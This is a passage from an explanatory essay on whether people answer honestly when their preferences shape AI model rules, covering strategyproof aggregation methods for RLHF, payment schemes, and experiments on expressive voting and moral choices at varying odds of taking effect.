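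A method that removes every incentive to lie (a "strategyproof" method) can also do badly. Suppose ten raters each have a favourite reply, worth 1 to that person and nothing to the others, and there is also a compromise worth 0.99 to everyone. The compromise is worth 9.9 to the group, while any one person's favourite is worth only 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method can miss such compromises and, with k raters, deliver as little as 1/k of the benefit the group could have had. This too is a worst case, and it applies even with unlimited data.

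The paper then proposes a method that avoids this limit by adding assumptions. The method estimates each rater's weights from her comparisons, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight across raters for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic medians that the margins allow. The key assumption is that the developer can adjust every feature independently, for instance by making replies briefer without making them colder. A rater who wants more warmth then gains nothing by lying about brevity, and lying about warmth can only move the median away from what she wants.

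Answering honestly is only approximately a rater's best strategy under this method, because errors in estimating weights can occasionally turn a like into a dislike. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so making four times as many halves it. The method therefore suits a small panel whose members each answer many questions better than a large public exercise in which each person answers a few.

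With enough raters and comparisons, the method approaches the behaviour that is best for the group as a whole, but only if the median weight approaches the average weight as more people join. If most people mildly dislike a feature and a minority badly needs it, as with the Pell Grant, the median still differs from the average and reflects the majority's preference, however many raters there are.

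### Menus, issues and a random rater

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe how every strategyproof method in effect offers each participant a menu of possible results that depends only on what the others said, then gives that participant the result they like best. In the earlier example, one person's ideal is 8 and the others report 2, 4, 5 and 6. Under the median, his menu runs from 4 to 5, and an honest report gets him 5, the result closest to his ideal. Under the average, his menu runs from 3.4 to 5.4, but an honest report still gets him 5, and he would have to report 10 to get 5.4.

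Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that satisfaction is a weighted sum of features, and they set aside how to estimate the weights. One of the two kinds of method they study, voting by issues, treats each choice between two replies as a separate vote and counts only which side people take. Someone who cares strongly about a choice can't gain influence by exaggerating, because the method doesn't record how much anyone cares.

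In a random dictatorship, the system picks one participant at random and does what she would want. Her answers matter only if it picks her, and in that case she wants them to be accurate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can match the average effects of this lottery, at least closely, by varying its replies, so the developer doesn't have to run one. If 70% of participants want a labelled guess and 30% want a refusal, the model gives a labelled guess 70% of the time.

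A random dictatorship can deprive the group of almost all the possible benefit when a few people need something badly and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this loss in data on choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot replies. The loss was limited in all four, although some of the 2,387 people who compared chatbot replies would have been worse off under a random dictatorship than with a model that chose at random. A method that ignores strength of feeling leaves people no way to benefit from exaggerating it, but it also can't give more weight to a minority with much more at stake.

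One of their results seems to contradict the work on Borda counts. They prove that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if raters always pick the reply they prefer and the training questions match the ones users later ask. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume instead that raters are inconsistent, so that someone with a slight preference might pick her favourite 60% of the time and someone with a strong one 95%. How often a rater picks a reply then indicates how strongly she prefers it, so she can gain by acting more certain than she is. A rater who already picks her favourite every time can't exaggerate in this way.

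The proof also covers only a model that divides its replies in proportion to the votes. If the developer trains the model to always give the highest-scoring reply, the journalist's lie about the refusal works again. Developers commonly train their models to favor high-scoring replies to some degree, so the proof probably doesn't apply to the chatbots people use.

### Paying for honesty

Economists have another remedy, which is to charge people for their influence. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a provider that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a score for every possible output, and the provider maximises the total, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without charges, a group that values every output at least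 a little, but some more than others, can always gain by scoring its least favourite below its true value.

Sun and colleagues adapt the well-known Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment scheme, in which each group pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose the provider has to choose between models A and B, and the other groups value A at 6 in total and B at 10. A hospital that values A at 7 and B at 2 changes the choice from B to A, by 13 to 12, and pays the 4 that the others lose. It gains 5 by getting A instead of B, so it is better off by 1. If the hospital valued A at only 5, it could still get A chosen by claiming 7, but it would gain 3 and pay 4, so the lie would leave it worse off.

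The researchers tested the scheme on Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, with one simulated group that wanted harmless replies and another that wanted funny ones. When the groups overstated their size or exaggerated their preferences, they got a model they liked better, but the charge outweighed the gain. The researchers programmed these lies, so the test shows that the arithmetic works on a real model, but not how people would behave. Calculating the exact charges takes an extra training run for each group.

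A scheme like this could suit hospitals buying a service. It is a poor fit for a public process, because a company that charged citizens to change its rules would give richer citizens more influence.

Other schemes pay participants for honest opinions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several for cases where nobody can check the answers. One is the Bayesian truth serum, which pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than participants predicted. These payments work best on people who have no stake in the result. Someone who badly wants to change how a chatbot discusses religion might give up a few dollars to do it, and would have more reason to if promised that the input was binding.

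### Whether people would find the lie

These theorems prove that people could gain by lying, but not that anyone notices or tries. A person exaggerating on a simple scale needs to know little more than which side of the average she is on. The journalist needs to know much more to lie about the refusal: which replies the developer will compare, roughly how others will rank them, and how the scores will shape the model. Raters seldom have this information.

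One person also gains little by misreporting in a large group. Among 1,000 raters, one person who reports 10 instead of 8 raises the average by 0.002, while a hundred people who do so raise it by 0.2. An organised campaign therefore has much more to gain than a lone participant, and its leaders can work out which false answers everyone should give. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists defences against coalitions of realistic size, with limited information and rationality, among the field's unsolved problems.

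The theorems also assume that each rater has a settled preference to report or hide. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many raters lack one, especially on questions of value. In the two training datasets they analyzed, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, far more than one strategic rater among 1,000 could.

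## Expressive and moral motives when an answer may not count

Lying to sway a result makes sense only for someone who thinks her answer might matter, and many people who vote in large groups have little reason to think so. Some economists predict that the less likely an answer is to affect the result, the more people will say the admirable thing, because they give up less by saying it.

### The price of an admirable vote

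*Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) traces the tests of this idea to a thought experiment by the economist Gordon Tullock. Someone who would not give $100 to charity votes on whether to tax everyone in her group $100 and donate the money. If her vote has a 1-in-1,000 chance of deciding the result, voting yes costs her 10 cents on average. If standing up for the charity is worth $5 to her, she votes yes. When everyone reasons this way, the tax passes and each person pays $100 that none of them would have given alone.

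In the earlier formula, the gain from voting yes was Δp × v, the rise in the chance of adoption multiplied by what adoption is worth to the voter. An expressive voter also gets a fixed satisfaction, m, from voting yes, whatever the result, so her gain is Δp × v + m. If v is −$100 and m is $5, she votes yes whenever Δp is below 5%. Economists call this the low-cost theory of expressive voting, which Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky set out in 1993.

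Suppose a lawyer votes for a rule against chatbots guessing because she wants to tell off a chatbot company. Telling it off is worth $5 to her, but living with the rule would be as bad for her as losing $100. If the company hasn't promised to adopt the result, her yes vote has no expected cost. If it has, and she has a 1-in-1,000 chance of deciding a large vote, the expected cost is 10 cents, so she still votes yes. On a nine-person panel that decides by majority, her chance of deciding the result is about 27% if each of the other members is equally likely to vote either way. With the same promise, her yes vote then has an expected cost of about $27, so she votes no. If people weigh their votes this way, a binding promise should reduce expressive answers on a small panel but have almost no effect on them in a large vote.

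People do vote when they can't affect the result. Tyran and Wagner cite a study of French presidential elections in which voters in some overseas territories could see exit polls from the mainland before they voted. This lowered turnout by about 11%, but many people voted anyway. Their motives need not have been admirable. Brennan and James Buchanan compared voters to sports fans, who cheer out of loyalty, without expecting to help their team win. According to Tyran and Wagner, many people who voted for Britain to leave the European Union, out of patriotism or in protest, said afterwards that they would have voted to stay if they had known that leaving could really happen. But their regret is weak evidence of what they were thinking when they voted.

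### Consequences, duty and the odds

The satisfaction in these examples could come from sources such as loyalty, anger or a wish to look good. Chen and Schonger focus on duty, the sense that an act is right or wrong regardless of its consequences. They ask when the probability that a decision will take effect can change a moral choice.

Their setting is the dictator game, a standard experiment in which one person divides a sum of money between herself and a recipient. Suppose she has $20 and decides to give away d. With probability π, the experimenters carry out her decision. Otherwise, they impose a division fixed in advance.

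If she cares only about consequences, her expected satisfaction is

π × u(20 − d, d) + (1 − π) × u(the fixed division),

where u is her satisfaction with what each side receives. Her choice has no effect on the second part. In the first part, π changes the size of the total but not which gift produces the highest one. If $4 is the best gift when the decision is certain to count, it is also the best gift at odds of one in a hundred. This holds even if she cares a great deal about the recipient or about what the recipient will think of her, since those are consequences too.

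Chen and Schonger prove this without assuming that people calculate averages correctly. They assume only that she prefers one gamble to another if the first gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every level of satisfaction. Several theories that allow people to misjudge probabilities meet this condition, including the best-known modern version of prospect theory. So overestimating small chances can't explain a change in her gift.

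A person moved purely by duty doesn't respond to the odds either. In Chen and Schonger's definition, she first rules out every option that falls short of her duty, and considers consequences only when choosing among the rest. For example, if she believes she must give at least half, she will do so whatever the odds.

The chance that a decision counts matters only to someone who weighs the two motives against each other. Suppose she feels she ought to give, and writing down the first dollar of a gift is worth $1.20 to her whether or not the gift goes through, with each further dollar worth 20 cents less than the one before. For simplicity, assume she doesn't care what the charity receives. Each dollar she writes down costs her, on average, a dollar times the chance that her decision counts. If that chance is 15 in 16, the cost is 94 cents, so she gives $2. If it is 3 in 16, the cost is 19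 cents, so she gives $6.

She becomes more generous because she thinks it is her duty to give more than she would out of self-interest. If she thought her duty was to give less than she would otherwise choose, lower odds would reduce her gift. In the usual case, where the two motives add up, lower odds move people towards what they see as their duty. Chen and Schonger also construct less usual preferences under which lower odds move people away from it.

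Under incentive theory, people's answers can jump only when the chance that the answers will count reaches zero. If people have mixed motives, their answers can shift gradually as that chance falls from certainty to zero.

### Sealed envelopes and a shredder

In Zurich, Chen and Schonger asked 264 people aged 18 to 30 how much of a sum of money, usually 20 Swiss francs, they would give to Doctors Without Borders. They first showed participants a numbered wheel and a paper shredder, and opened the shredder's bin to prove that it destroyed paper. Each participant wrote down a gift and sealed it in an envelope, knowing the chance that the experimenters would carry it out, which was either 15 in 16 or 3 in 16. The experimenters then spun the wheel and shredded the losing envelopes unread. Because nobody saw the gifts in those envelopes, they could not impress anyone, including the experimenters,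 or contribute to science.

On average, people with high odds gave 25% of their money and people with low odds gave 38%. The evidence is thin because the shredder destroyed most of the envelopes, leaving only 71. In the main statistical analysis, the effect was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use.

Chen and Schonger found a similar pattern in a larger online experiment. They gave 902 people a 50-cent bonus to divide with the Red Cross, with a 100%, 66%, 33%, 5% or 1% chance that the decision would count. The average gift rose steadily as that chance fell, from 18% of the bonus at 100% to 27% at 1%. This experiment had no shredder, so people could still have been trying to impress the researchers. The sums were also tiny, and the increase from 18% to 27% was less than a nickel.

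The researchers also tested whether some participants wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average, and so chose to give more to make up for the low odds that their decision would count. In the Zurich experiment, half the participants knew that the charity would get nothing if their decision didn't count, and half knew that it would get everything. Someone aiming for a certain average should give more at low odds in the first case and less in the second. Gifts rose at low odds in both cases, from 28% to 40% in the first and from 20% to 34% in the second.

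In Zurich, people spent roughly the same time on the decision at both odds of it counting, and those who took longer didn't give less. Carelessness when a decision was unlikely to count is therefore a less likely explanation, although time is a crude measure of thought.

The larger gifts are not dishonest. Someone who gives $2 at high odds and $6 at low odds may hold the same views throughout, with only the cost of acting on her duty changing. An organiser might prefer answers given at low odds to learn what people think is right, but should prefer answers given at high odds to learn which rule they would accept at their own expense.

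Chen and Schonger also warn that carrying out only one randomly drawn answer, which experimenters do to keep the answers independent, can bias the results. Because each answer is less likely to count, people with mixed motives may look more generous than they would if the decision were certain to take effect. Raising the stakes would not remove the bias. Random selection that is meant to prevent strategic answers could therefore encourage expressive ones. If a company asked about 275 rules and adopted the result for one of them at random, each result would have less than a 0.4% chance of taking effect, even before accounting for the small influence of a single vote.

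Chen and Schonger mention two patterns outside the laboratory that resemble their result. Members of ethnic groups that are more likely to be called to donate bone marrow are less likely to join the donor registry. And in a review of research on Down's syndrome, prospective parents were more likely to choose abortion as the prospect became more real, from a hypothetical question to a high risk to a diagnosis. Nobody assigned those odds at random, and people can change their minds later, so other differences could explain both patterns.

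### Votes that set money against morals

In a vote, unlike a private gift, other people help decide the result and often have to live with it. In *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) tested whether people vote more ethically as their influence shrinks. As Tyran and Wagner describe the design, voters chose between a selfish option, which paid them more, and an ethical one, which shared money more equally and produced more of it in total. They could also abstain and avoid a small voting fee. The experimenters then picked one active voter at random and carried out that person's choice for the whole group. By changing the number of active voters, they varied each person's chance of deciding the result from 9% to 100%.

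The 104 participants behaved roughly as the low-cost theory predicts. As their influence fell, those who voted were more likely to choose the ethical option. However, support for the selfish option changed more steeply than support for the ethical one, partly because people could abstain. Some of the apparent rise in ethical voting at low influence therefore comes from selfish voters abstaining. A company that compared an advisory vote with a binding one could likewise mistake such abstentions for a shift toward ethical choices if it looked only at the people who took part.

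In *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict*, Tyran (2004) found that expressive voting was common but did not depend on how much money a yes vote was likely to cost the voter. Tyran gave each of 220 people about $10 and had them vote on donating the money to charity. In one version, everyone had to donate if enough people approved, while in the other, only those who had voted yes had to. Tyran also varied the share of yes votes needed, from 1% to 99%, and asked people how they expected others to vote.

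Suppose the proposal needs 50% support. Under the first version, a person who expects 10% support and a person who expects 90% both have little chance of deciding the result, so the low-cost theory predicts that both will feel free to vote yes, while a person who expects a close vote will be more careful with her money. But approval tended to rise with the support people expected. Tyran's explanation is that people enjoy being on the winning side, so their expectations affect the benefit of an expressive vote and not its cost. Supporting a proposal could also lead people to assume that others support it.

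Other experiments fall between these two. Moses Shayo and Alon Harel had groups divide $50, and varied each voter's chance of deciding the result from 24% down to 0.01%. As that chance fell, support for an equal split rose from 29% to 40% among voters with money at stake, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Between 75% and 100% of observers in the same groups, who had no money at stake, supported the equal split, whatever their influence. Having money at stake apparently mattered much more than the chance of deciding the result.

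Alastair Fischer asked 82 students in an Australian class to vote under eight different rules, some public and some private, on whether one of them would keep $200 or the money would go to charity. Only 20 students ever changed their answer. The low-cost theory explained those 20 students' choices reasonably well, but there was no significant effect in the class as a whole. An average can therefore hide a minority who respond to how much influence they have.

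Of the nine studies in Tyran and Wagner's tally, two clearly support the low-cost theory, three support it weakly and four do not support it. Limits in the methods make the theory harder to test. In a majority vote, experimenters can't set each voter's influence precisely, and adding voters to reduce it also changes how many people the result affects. Letting one randomly chosen voter decide makes the odds exact, but it also draws attention to those odds and makes that voter solely responsible for the result.

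Responsibility may push people in the opposite direction. According to Nautilus, the economist Gustav Tinghög and colleagues found that 68% of people declined to give another person more when voting in a group, compared with 57% when choosing alone. The figure was about halfway between when one randomly chosen member would decide for the group. The study builds on research by Nora Szech, who found that people in groups feel less responsible for the outcome and are more willing to choose selfishly, such as by letting a mouse die for money.

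If people's guilt shrank in proportion to their influence, their choices wouldn't change, because the benefit to them would shrink at the same rate. They become less generous only if they feel even less responsible than their reduced influence justifies. Alternatively, some of the group's votes may have been expressions of envy. Giving people less influence doesn't reliably make their answers more virtuous.

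### Who is watching, and how the organiser asks

Some people give the admirable answer so that others will admire them. How this motive affects their answers depends on what the audience can see. Chen and Schonger contrast their study with one by James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim, in which recipients sat in the room and knew the odds that the giver's decision would count, but not whether a particular division came from the giver or from chance. Givers became more generous as their decision became more likely to count. At low odds, a stingy giver could hide because the recipient might blame chance. If the audience had seen every choice, including those that didn't count, givers facing low odds could have looked generous with little risk of having to give anything up.

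Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, analyze the case where others see a person's answer whether or not it takes effect. The answer's real cost and benefit shrink with the probability of implementation, but the reward for looking good stays the same. A one-in-ten chance of implementation therefore has the same effect on a person's choice as making her care ten times as much about her image. In a public discussion about rules for an AI model, where others hear each person's view, image could be the main thing at stake if the result is only advisory.

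Their experiment also shows that the form of the question affects people's answers. At the University of Bonn, 697 participants could take money for themselves or direct €350 to treat five tuberculosis patients in India, which the researchers calculated would save one life on average. Some made a single choice between €100 and the donation. Others filled in a list of 21 choices, in which the amount of money rose from nothing to €200 in steps of €10, and the experimenters drew one row at random. In both formats, they carried out the choices of only one pair of participants per session.

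In half of the sessions, a procedure prevented the experimenters from knowing who had chosen what. In the others, participants knew they would have to read their choice aloud to a committee of three, who would rate how generous it was. The table shows the share of participants who chose to save a life instead of taking €100.

| Format | Choices hidden | Choices read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 59% | 63% |
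| List of 21 choices | 48% | 72% |

An audience raised the share by 24 percentage points when people used the list, but by only 4 points when they made a single choice, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Bénabou and colleagues explain this with two effects. In a single choice, a moderately generous person who turns down €100 looks the same as someone who would turn down any sum. On the list, she would have to turn down much larger sums to look as good, and if she cares only a little about her image, she doesn't try.

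When the audience matters a lot, the list lets people look highly moral while giving up less money. Someone who turns down every amount up to €200 appears to have sacrificed €200, but gives up only €100 on average because the experimenters draw just one row. People who care about consequences and their image can then look as if no amount would get them to act immorally.

The differences between the two formats narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065 and 0.070), and the researchers call the experiment a proof of concept. When they replaced the donation with a voucher for the university shop in a further experiment with 366 people, the two formats produced similar results, which suggests that the differences come from the moral content. A company that asks how many extra refusals people would accept to prevent a harmful answer could therefore get different results from a scale than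 from a single yes/no question, and the gap could depend on who hears their responses.

Self-image can influence people even in a vote that binds a government. Before a Swiss national ballot on animal welfare, Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues sent voters a message about evidence that "good-hearted people tend to be good to animals" (*Self-signaling in voting*). The message contained no information about what the proposal would do, but people who received it agreed more with arguments in favour and more often reported voting yes. The votes were self-reported, so some people may have changed only what they reported, not how they voted.

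### Real and imagined dilemmas

Generosity is a simple case because almost everyone agrees that giving is admirable. Rules for AI models often set one moral principle against another, as when a model could prevent harm by lying. Philosophers study such conflicts with the trolley problem, which asks whether someone should sacrifice one person to save several others. A person who looks only at consequences says yes, while the deontological answer is no, on the grounds that killing is wrong whatever the result.

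In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) asked people whether they would sacrifice one person to save three, in a hypothetical version and in one where real lives were at stake in the statistical sense. About 25% refused in both versions. Earlier evidence is divided. Bénabou and colleagues' review of it describes a 2015 study in which people could redirect meals among children in an orphanage, and their real behaviour matched their moral judgments.

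In a 2018 experiment, Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets led people to believe they were deciding which mice would receive electric shocks, though no mouse was shocked. Those who thought the shocks were real made significantly fewer deontological choices than other people said they would make in the same situation.

The mouse experiment fits Chen and Schonger's account, in which duty matters more as consequences become less likely. The trolley experiment doesn't fit it well, because people who weigh lives saved against a duty not to kill should also refuse more often when no lives are at stake. Perhaps too few people were close to changing their minds for an effect to appear. Neither dilemma asked people to give up money, so neither involved the self-interest that probably drives much of the change in experiments on generosity. When respondents have nothing to lose, their answers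 about AI rules may likewise depend less on whether those answers have real consequences.

People also make expressive choices when the consequences are real. In the same project, 593 people, mostly students, faced several other dilemmas. When asked to choose between sending €15 to a charity for children with cancer and giving €2 to another participant, 93% chose the charity. But when the donation required them to make a morally repugnant statement, anonymously and with no effect other than triggering the donation, 44% refused, although this cost the charity €15.

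Another version involved a group decision in which other people's choices had already made the donation impossible. At least a fifth of participants still voted for the charity, although this achieved nothing for it and reduced what the group as a whole would receive. To check for confusion, the researchers reversed the payoffs for another 122 people, so that the principled choice also had the better result. Between 88% and 96% of them chose it, which suggests that most people understood what they were deciding.

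The refusal to make a statement is closely relevant to votes about AI rules, because those votes ask people to endorse sentences. Someone might think that a chatbot should occasionally mislead a violent man about where his wife is staying, and still be unwilling to press Agree on "The AI may lie." Promising that the vote will be binding wouldn't necessarily change that person's answer, since a large minority refused to make the repugnant statement even when refusing meant a sick child's charity would really lose money.

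An organiser also cannot identify "expressive people" in advance and adjust for them. In *Ends versus Means*, answers to the trolley problem had a correlation of 0.16 (1 would be a perfect match) with behaviour in a dilemma about lying, and almost none with the other choices. Half of the participants chose principle over consequences in two or three of the six main dilemmas, and only about 10% never did. People's choices seem to depend more on the wording and setting of a moral question than on a fixed personality type.

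### Why values have no answer key

Researchers can test for expressive answers to factual questions by paying for correct ones. For example, supporters of two parties might disagree about whether unemployment rose under the last government. If offering a dollar for the right answer narrows the gap between the parties, some people had been answering to support their party rather than to report what they believed. If the gap remains, they may believe their answers, or they may care more about supporting their party than about earning a dollar.

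Researchers can't pay people for correct answers about whether an AI should refuse to answer when it is unsure, because there is no official answer to check against. Paying people to agree with experts or with the majority would reward them for guessing what others think. Researchers could instead pay for accurate predictions about the facts in dispute, such as how many medical questions a stricter model would refuse. If people agree on the facts and still disagree about the rule, their disagreement is more likely to be about values, though some may still be answering to show support for a side.

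The closest thing to paying people for honest answers about values is making them live with the results. The prospect of using a chatbot that follows the rule she voted for gives the lawyer a reason to think past her anger, but only if she uses the chatbot and her vote noticeably affects it. Experiments in which people's choices train an algorithm create this kind of consequence on a small scale.

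## Experiments that vary the chance of a vote being carried out

Economists have tested two predictions by having groups vote on real proposals with real prices, and varying the probability that a winning vote will take effect. According to incentive theory, the share voting yes should be the same at any probability above zero. If voters act partly on moral motives, the share should rise gradually as the probability falls.

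### Water guides for New Mexico

Cummings and Taylor (1998), in *Does Realism Matter in Contingent Valuation Surveys?*, ran an early test with groups in Atlanta, who voted on whether to pay for booklets about an environmental hazard for poor households in New Mexico. Cummings and Osborne (1996), in *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods*, describe how votes on such a booklet worked. The booklet was for people living above a possibly contaminated aquifer and described how to have their well water tested for free. If more than half the group voted yes, each person paid $10, enough for two booklets. In a hypothetical version, the experimenters asked people to suppose they were voting, and told them what they "would" pay instead of what they "will" pay. Participants first spent up to an hour trading in experimental auctions, because people may spend earned money more carefully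 than money they have just been given.

Cummings and Taylor varied the probability that a vote would have real consequences. They concluded that the link between an answer and a payment "must be rather powerful" before answers become accurate. This contradicts the prediction that any chance above zero is enough to make them accurate.

Carson and colleagues offer an explanation that would be consistent with the theory. People in Atlanta might have thought that another group would pay for the booklets if theirs didn't, or that strong support would encourage a fundraising drive in the city. A yes vote would then have a second possible benefit, so support could fall as the vote became more likely to be carried out, even if everyone was rational.

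### Ticket stubs and a ten-sided die

To remove any second benefit, Carson and colleagues needed something people could get only through the vote. In April 2001 they recruited visitors to a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona, and paid them $10 each to take part. The groups voted on whether to buy everyone in the room a ticket stub from the game at which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games played. One of the researchers had attended the game and collected the stubs in and around the ballpark. Only one of more than 400 participants had ever seen one of these stubs.

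If more than half of a group voted yes, everyone paid $10 and received a stub. In other versions, a winning vote took effect only if a ten-sided die landed on certain numbers, such as 1 or 2 for a 20% chance. The researchers also ran two versions with a deliberate second benefit, in which everyone got the stub free if the vote passed but the die ruled out payment.

The design separates two kinds of people. Someone who always reports honestly whether a stub is worth $10 to her would vote the same way in every version. Someone who is honest only when it is in her interest would vote the same way whenever the vote had some chance of being carried out and there was no free stub. She might vote differently if that chance were zero, and would be more likely to vote yes if a yes vote could get her a free stub.

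*Using Ex Ante Approaches to Obtain Credible Signals for Value* (Landry and List, 2007) reports similar votes at a Tucson card show, for ticket stubs from a game in which the American football player Barry Sanders reached second place in career rushing yards. The price was $5 or $10, and in one version a coin flip decided whether a winning vote would take effect. The table shows the share voting yes for the Sanders stubs, as reported by Poe and Vossler, with the number of voters in brackets.

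| Vote | 0% chance of taking effect | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripken stub, $10 | 60% (58) | 44% (50) | 48% (52) | 41% (46) | 46% (96) |
| Ripken stub, $10, with a chance of getting it free | – | 71% (49) | – | 58% (55) | – |
| Sanders stub, $5 | 84% (64) | – | 32% (59) | – | 33% (64) |
| Sanders stub, $10 | 75% (64) | – | 20% (59) | – | 19% (64) |

In the ordinary Ripken votes, support did not differ significantly among the four groups whose vote had some chance of being carried out (p = 0.92). Together, those groups had 45% support, significantly less than the 60% in the hypothetical vote (p = 0.04). Landry and List found a much larger gap between hypothetical and real votes, and no significant difference between votes with a 50% chance of being carried out and votes that were certain to be. Both experiments are therefore consistent with support changing once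 a vote has any chance of being carried out, but not changing further as that chance rises.

Carson and colleagues also see the votes with a chance of a free stub as evidence that people will misrepresent their preferences when doing so benefits them. But these people may have voted honestly. In the 20% version, a winning vote brought everyone a stub at an average cost of $2, while in the 80% version the average cost was $8. A person who valued the stub at $5 could honestly want the first proposal to pass and the second to fail. The result shows that people paid attention to the rules, but not that they lied. It also shows how a second benefit can make support fall gradually, from 71% at 20% odds to 58% at 80% and 46% at certainty. Carson and colleagues think Cummings and Taylor's results closely resemble this pattern.

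The flat part of the curve is less certain than it looks. Allowing for sampling error, true support for the Ripken stub at 20% odds could be anywhere from 19 points below support at certainty to 15 points above it, and a 15-point difference would be as large as the jump at zero. The researchers also list only seven session times for seven versions of the vote, so most versions probably ran just once, and anything unusual about a session could have affected its result.

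No one tested a chance between zero and 20% of the vote being carried out. Even at 20%, participants had far more influence than most members of the public would have over an AI model. In a group of 51 where each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, one person decides a majority vote about 11% of the time. If the vote has only a 20% chance of being carried out, that person's chance of changing the outcome falls to about 2%, which is tens of thousands of times greater than one in three million. These experiments cannot show whether people would take such a small chance seriously.

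Carson and colleagues also checked whether people voted more carelessly when their vote was less likely to be carried out. They found no sign of this when the chance was between 20% and 100%, but votes were significantly more erratic when it was zero. They suggest that the choice was too simple for carelessness to matter much when the vote had some chance of being carried out, and warn that badly designed surveys, which leave people to fill in many missing details, may produce a different result. People working through dozens of statements about chatbots may find it harder to concentrate than people deciding whether to buy one ticket stub.

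### Votes that only advise

Most consultations don't state the probability that the result will be carried out. Organisers say they will take the result into account, and participants have to guess how much. Vossler and Evans (2009), in *Bridging the Gap between the Field and the Lab*, recreated this situation by asking students to vote on paying for a classroom recycling container. The university had no plans to provide one, and students had no obvious way to buy and maintain one themselves, so a yes vote had no clear benefit beyond helping to get the container.

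In one version, the experimenters told students that their votes were advisory and that more yes votes would make the container more likely. Students valued it about as highly as they did in a binding vote. In a purely hypothetical vote, they valued it roughly twice as highly, according to Poe and Vossler. This supports the theory that an advisory vote can work as well as a binding one. However, the experimenters then decided by simple majority rule, though they had said the votes alone would not settle the matter. A company that wanted to repeat this test honestly would have to use the votes as it said it would.

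In two other versions, the experimenters cast a stated number of votes in advance, without revealing how they had voted. When they cast four, the 12 students could still decide the result even if all four votes were the same. When they cast 36, a student who suspected that nearly all of them went one way had reason to think the group was powerless. Vossler and Evans found bias in advisory votes only when students thought their votes couldn't matter. A company that lets staff weigh public votes against other concerns could face the same problem if participants assume that the staff have already decided.

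Vossler and colleagues compared a wider range of arrangements in their Quebec tree-planting experiment. They recruited 220 people, mostly through university mailing lists, and asked each to vote on 12 plantings priced between C$10 and C$75. Four groups voted under different rules.

| Version | People | What happened to the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 58 | A die picked one planting, and the chance of carrying it out equalled its share of yes votes |
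| Poker chips | 55 | Each vote put a chip in a bag, and one chip drawn at random decided the result |
| Undisclosed rule | 52 | People might have to pay, but didn't know how the votes would decide |
| No direct payment | 55 | Government agencies would receive the results |

The dice group valued a medium-sized planting at C$45, and the group without direct payment valued it at C$60, a 32% gap (p = 0.01). The researchers found no significant difference among the three groups that might have to pay. The dice sessions averaged 29 people, so one yes vote raised the chance of a given planting by about 0.3 percentage points. Voting yes to a C$75 planting therefore had an expected cost of about 22 cents. Even this small amount seems to have lowered people's valuations, perhaps because they could see that they might have to pay, depending on the dice.

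The dice and poker chips gave every vote the same influence, but individual valuations had about 70% more unexplained variation with the chips. Vossler and colleagues had expected people to find it harder to see that each chip affected only one planting. A clearer rule may therefore make answers more consistent even when it doesn't detectably change the average.

The gap was not significant for the 30 people in the group without direct payment who expected the authorities to take at least moderate account of their choices, though a test on so few people could easily have missed a moderate difference. But when the researchers included all 55, people who believed more strongly that their choices would have influence tended to place lower values on some features, especially the length of the planting. The researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause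 and effect than the comparison between the groups.

### A jump, a slope or a threshold

The ticket-stub votes suggest that people vote differently as soon as a vote has any chance of being carried out, the water booklets suggest that the chance has to be high, and the Quebec votes suggest a threshold somewhere above "weak" influence. These findings may be compatible. If people began to take a vote seriously at a 5% chance, the ticket-stub experiments would show the same result, because nobody voted at a chance between zero and 20%. If each person had a different threshold, the average response would change gradually as the chance rose.

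The type of good could also explain the disagreement. A ticket stub matters little morally, while a booklet that protects poor families from contaminated water is close to a charitable gift. Chen and Schonger's participants gave more to charity when their gifts were less likely to count, and a similar sense of duty could have raised support for the booklets at low odds. The recycling container is a partial counterexample, because it was also a good cause but students valued it about equally in advisory and binding votes. This slightly favours Carson and colleagues' explanation for the booklets, that people saw a second benefit. But the students never learned the odds that their advice would decide the matter, so the comparison can't rule out a moral motive.

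The jump has a more basic problem, because the researchers changed the wording as well as the odds in the hypothetical votes. They asked people what they would do in an imaginary vote, and any effect of that wording would look like an effect of having no influence. A cleaner test would use the same instructions and die in every version, including one in which no roll could make the vote binding.

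The effect of warnings is further evidence that people's votes don't depend only on how much influence they have. Economists' "cheap talk" scripts tell people that hypothetical votes tend to attract too much support, and ask them to vote as if the payment were real. Landry and List found that hypothetical votes with such a script were statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Cummings and Osborne reported the same from a programme of more than 70 experiments. They also found that people who had voted on one cause hypothetically and then for real later treated a hypothetical vote on another cause much like a real one.

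Neither the script nor the practice gave anyone more influence over the final vote. These results don't refute incentive theory, which makes no prediction about votes without consequences, but they show that people can answer realistically without an incentive. The scripts may make people think about the cost, or just tell them which answer the experimenter considers excessive. A developer would have trouble writing a similar warning about AI rules, because nobody knows in which direction hypothetical answers about those rules are biased.

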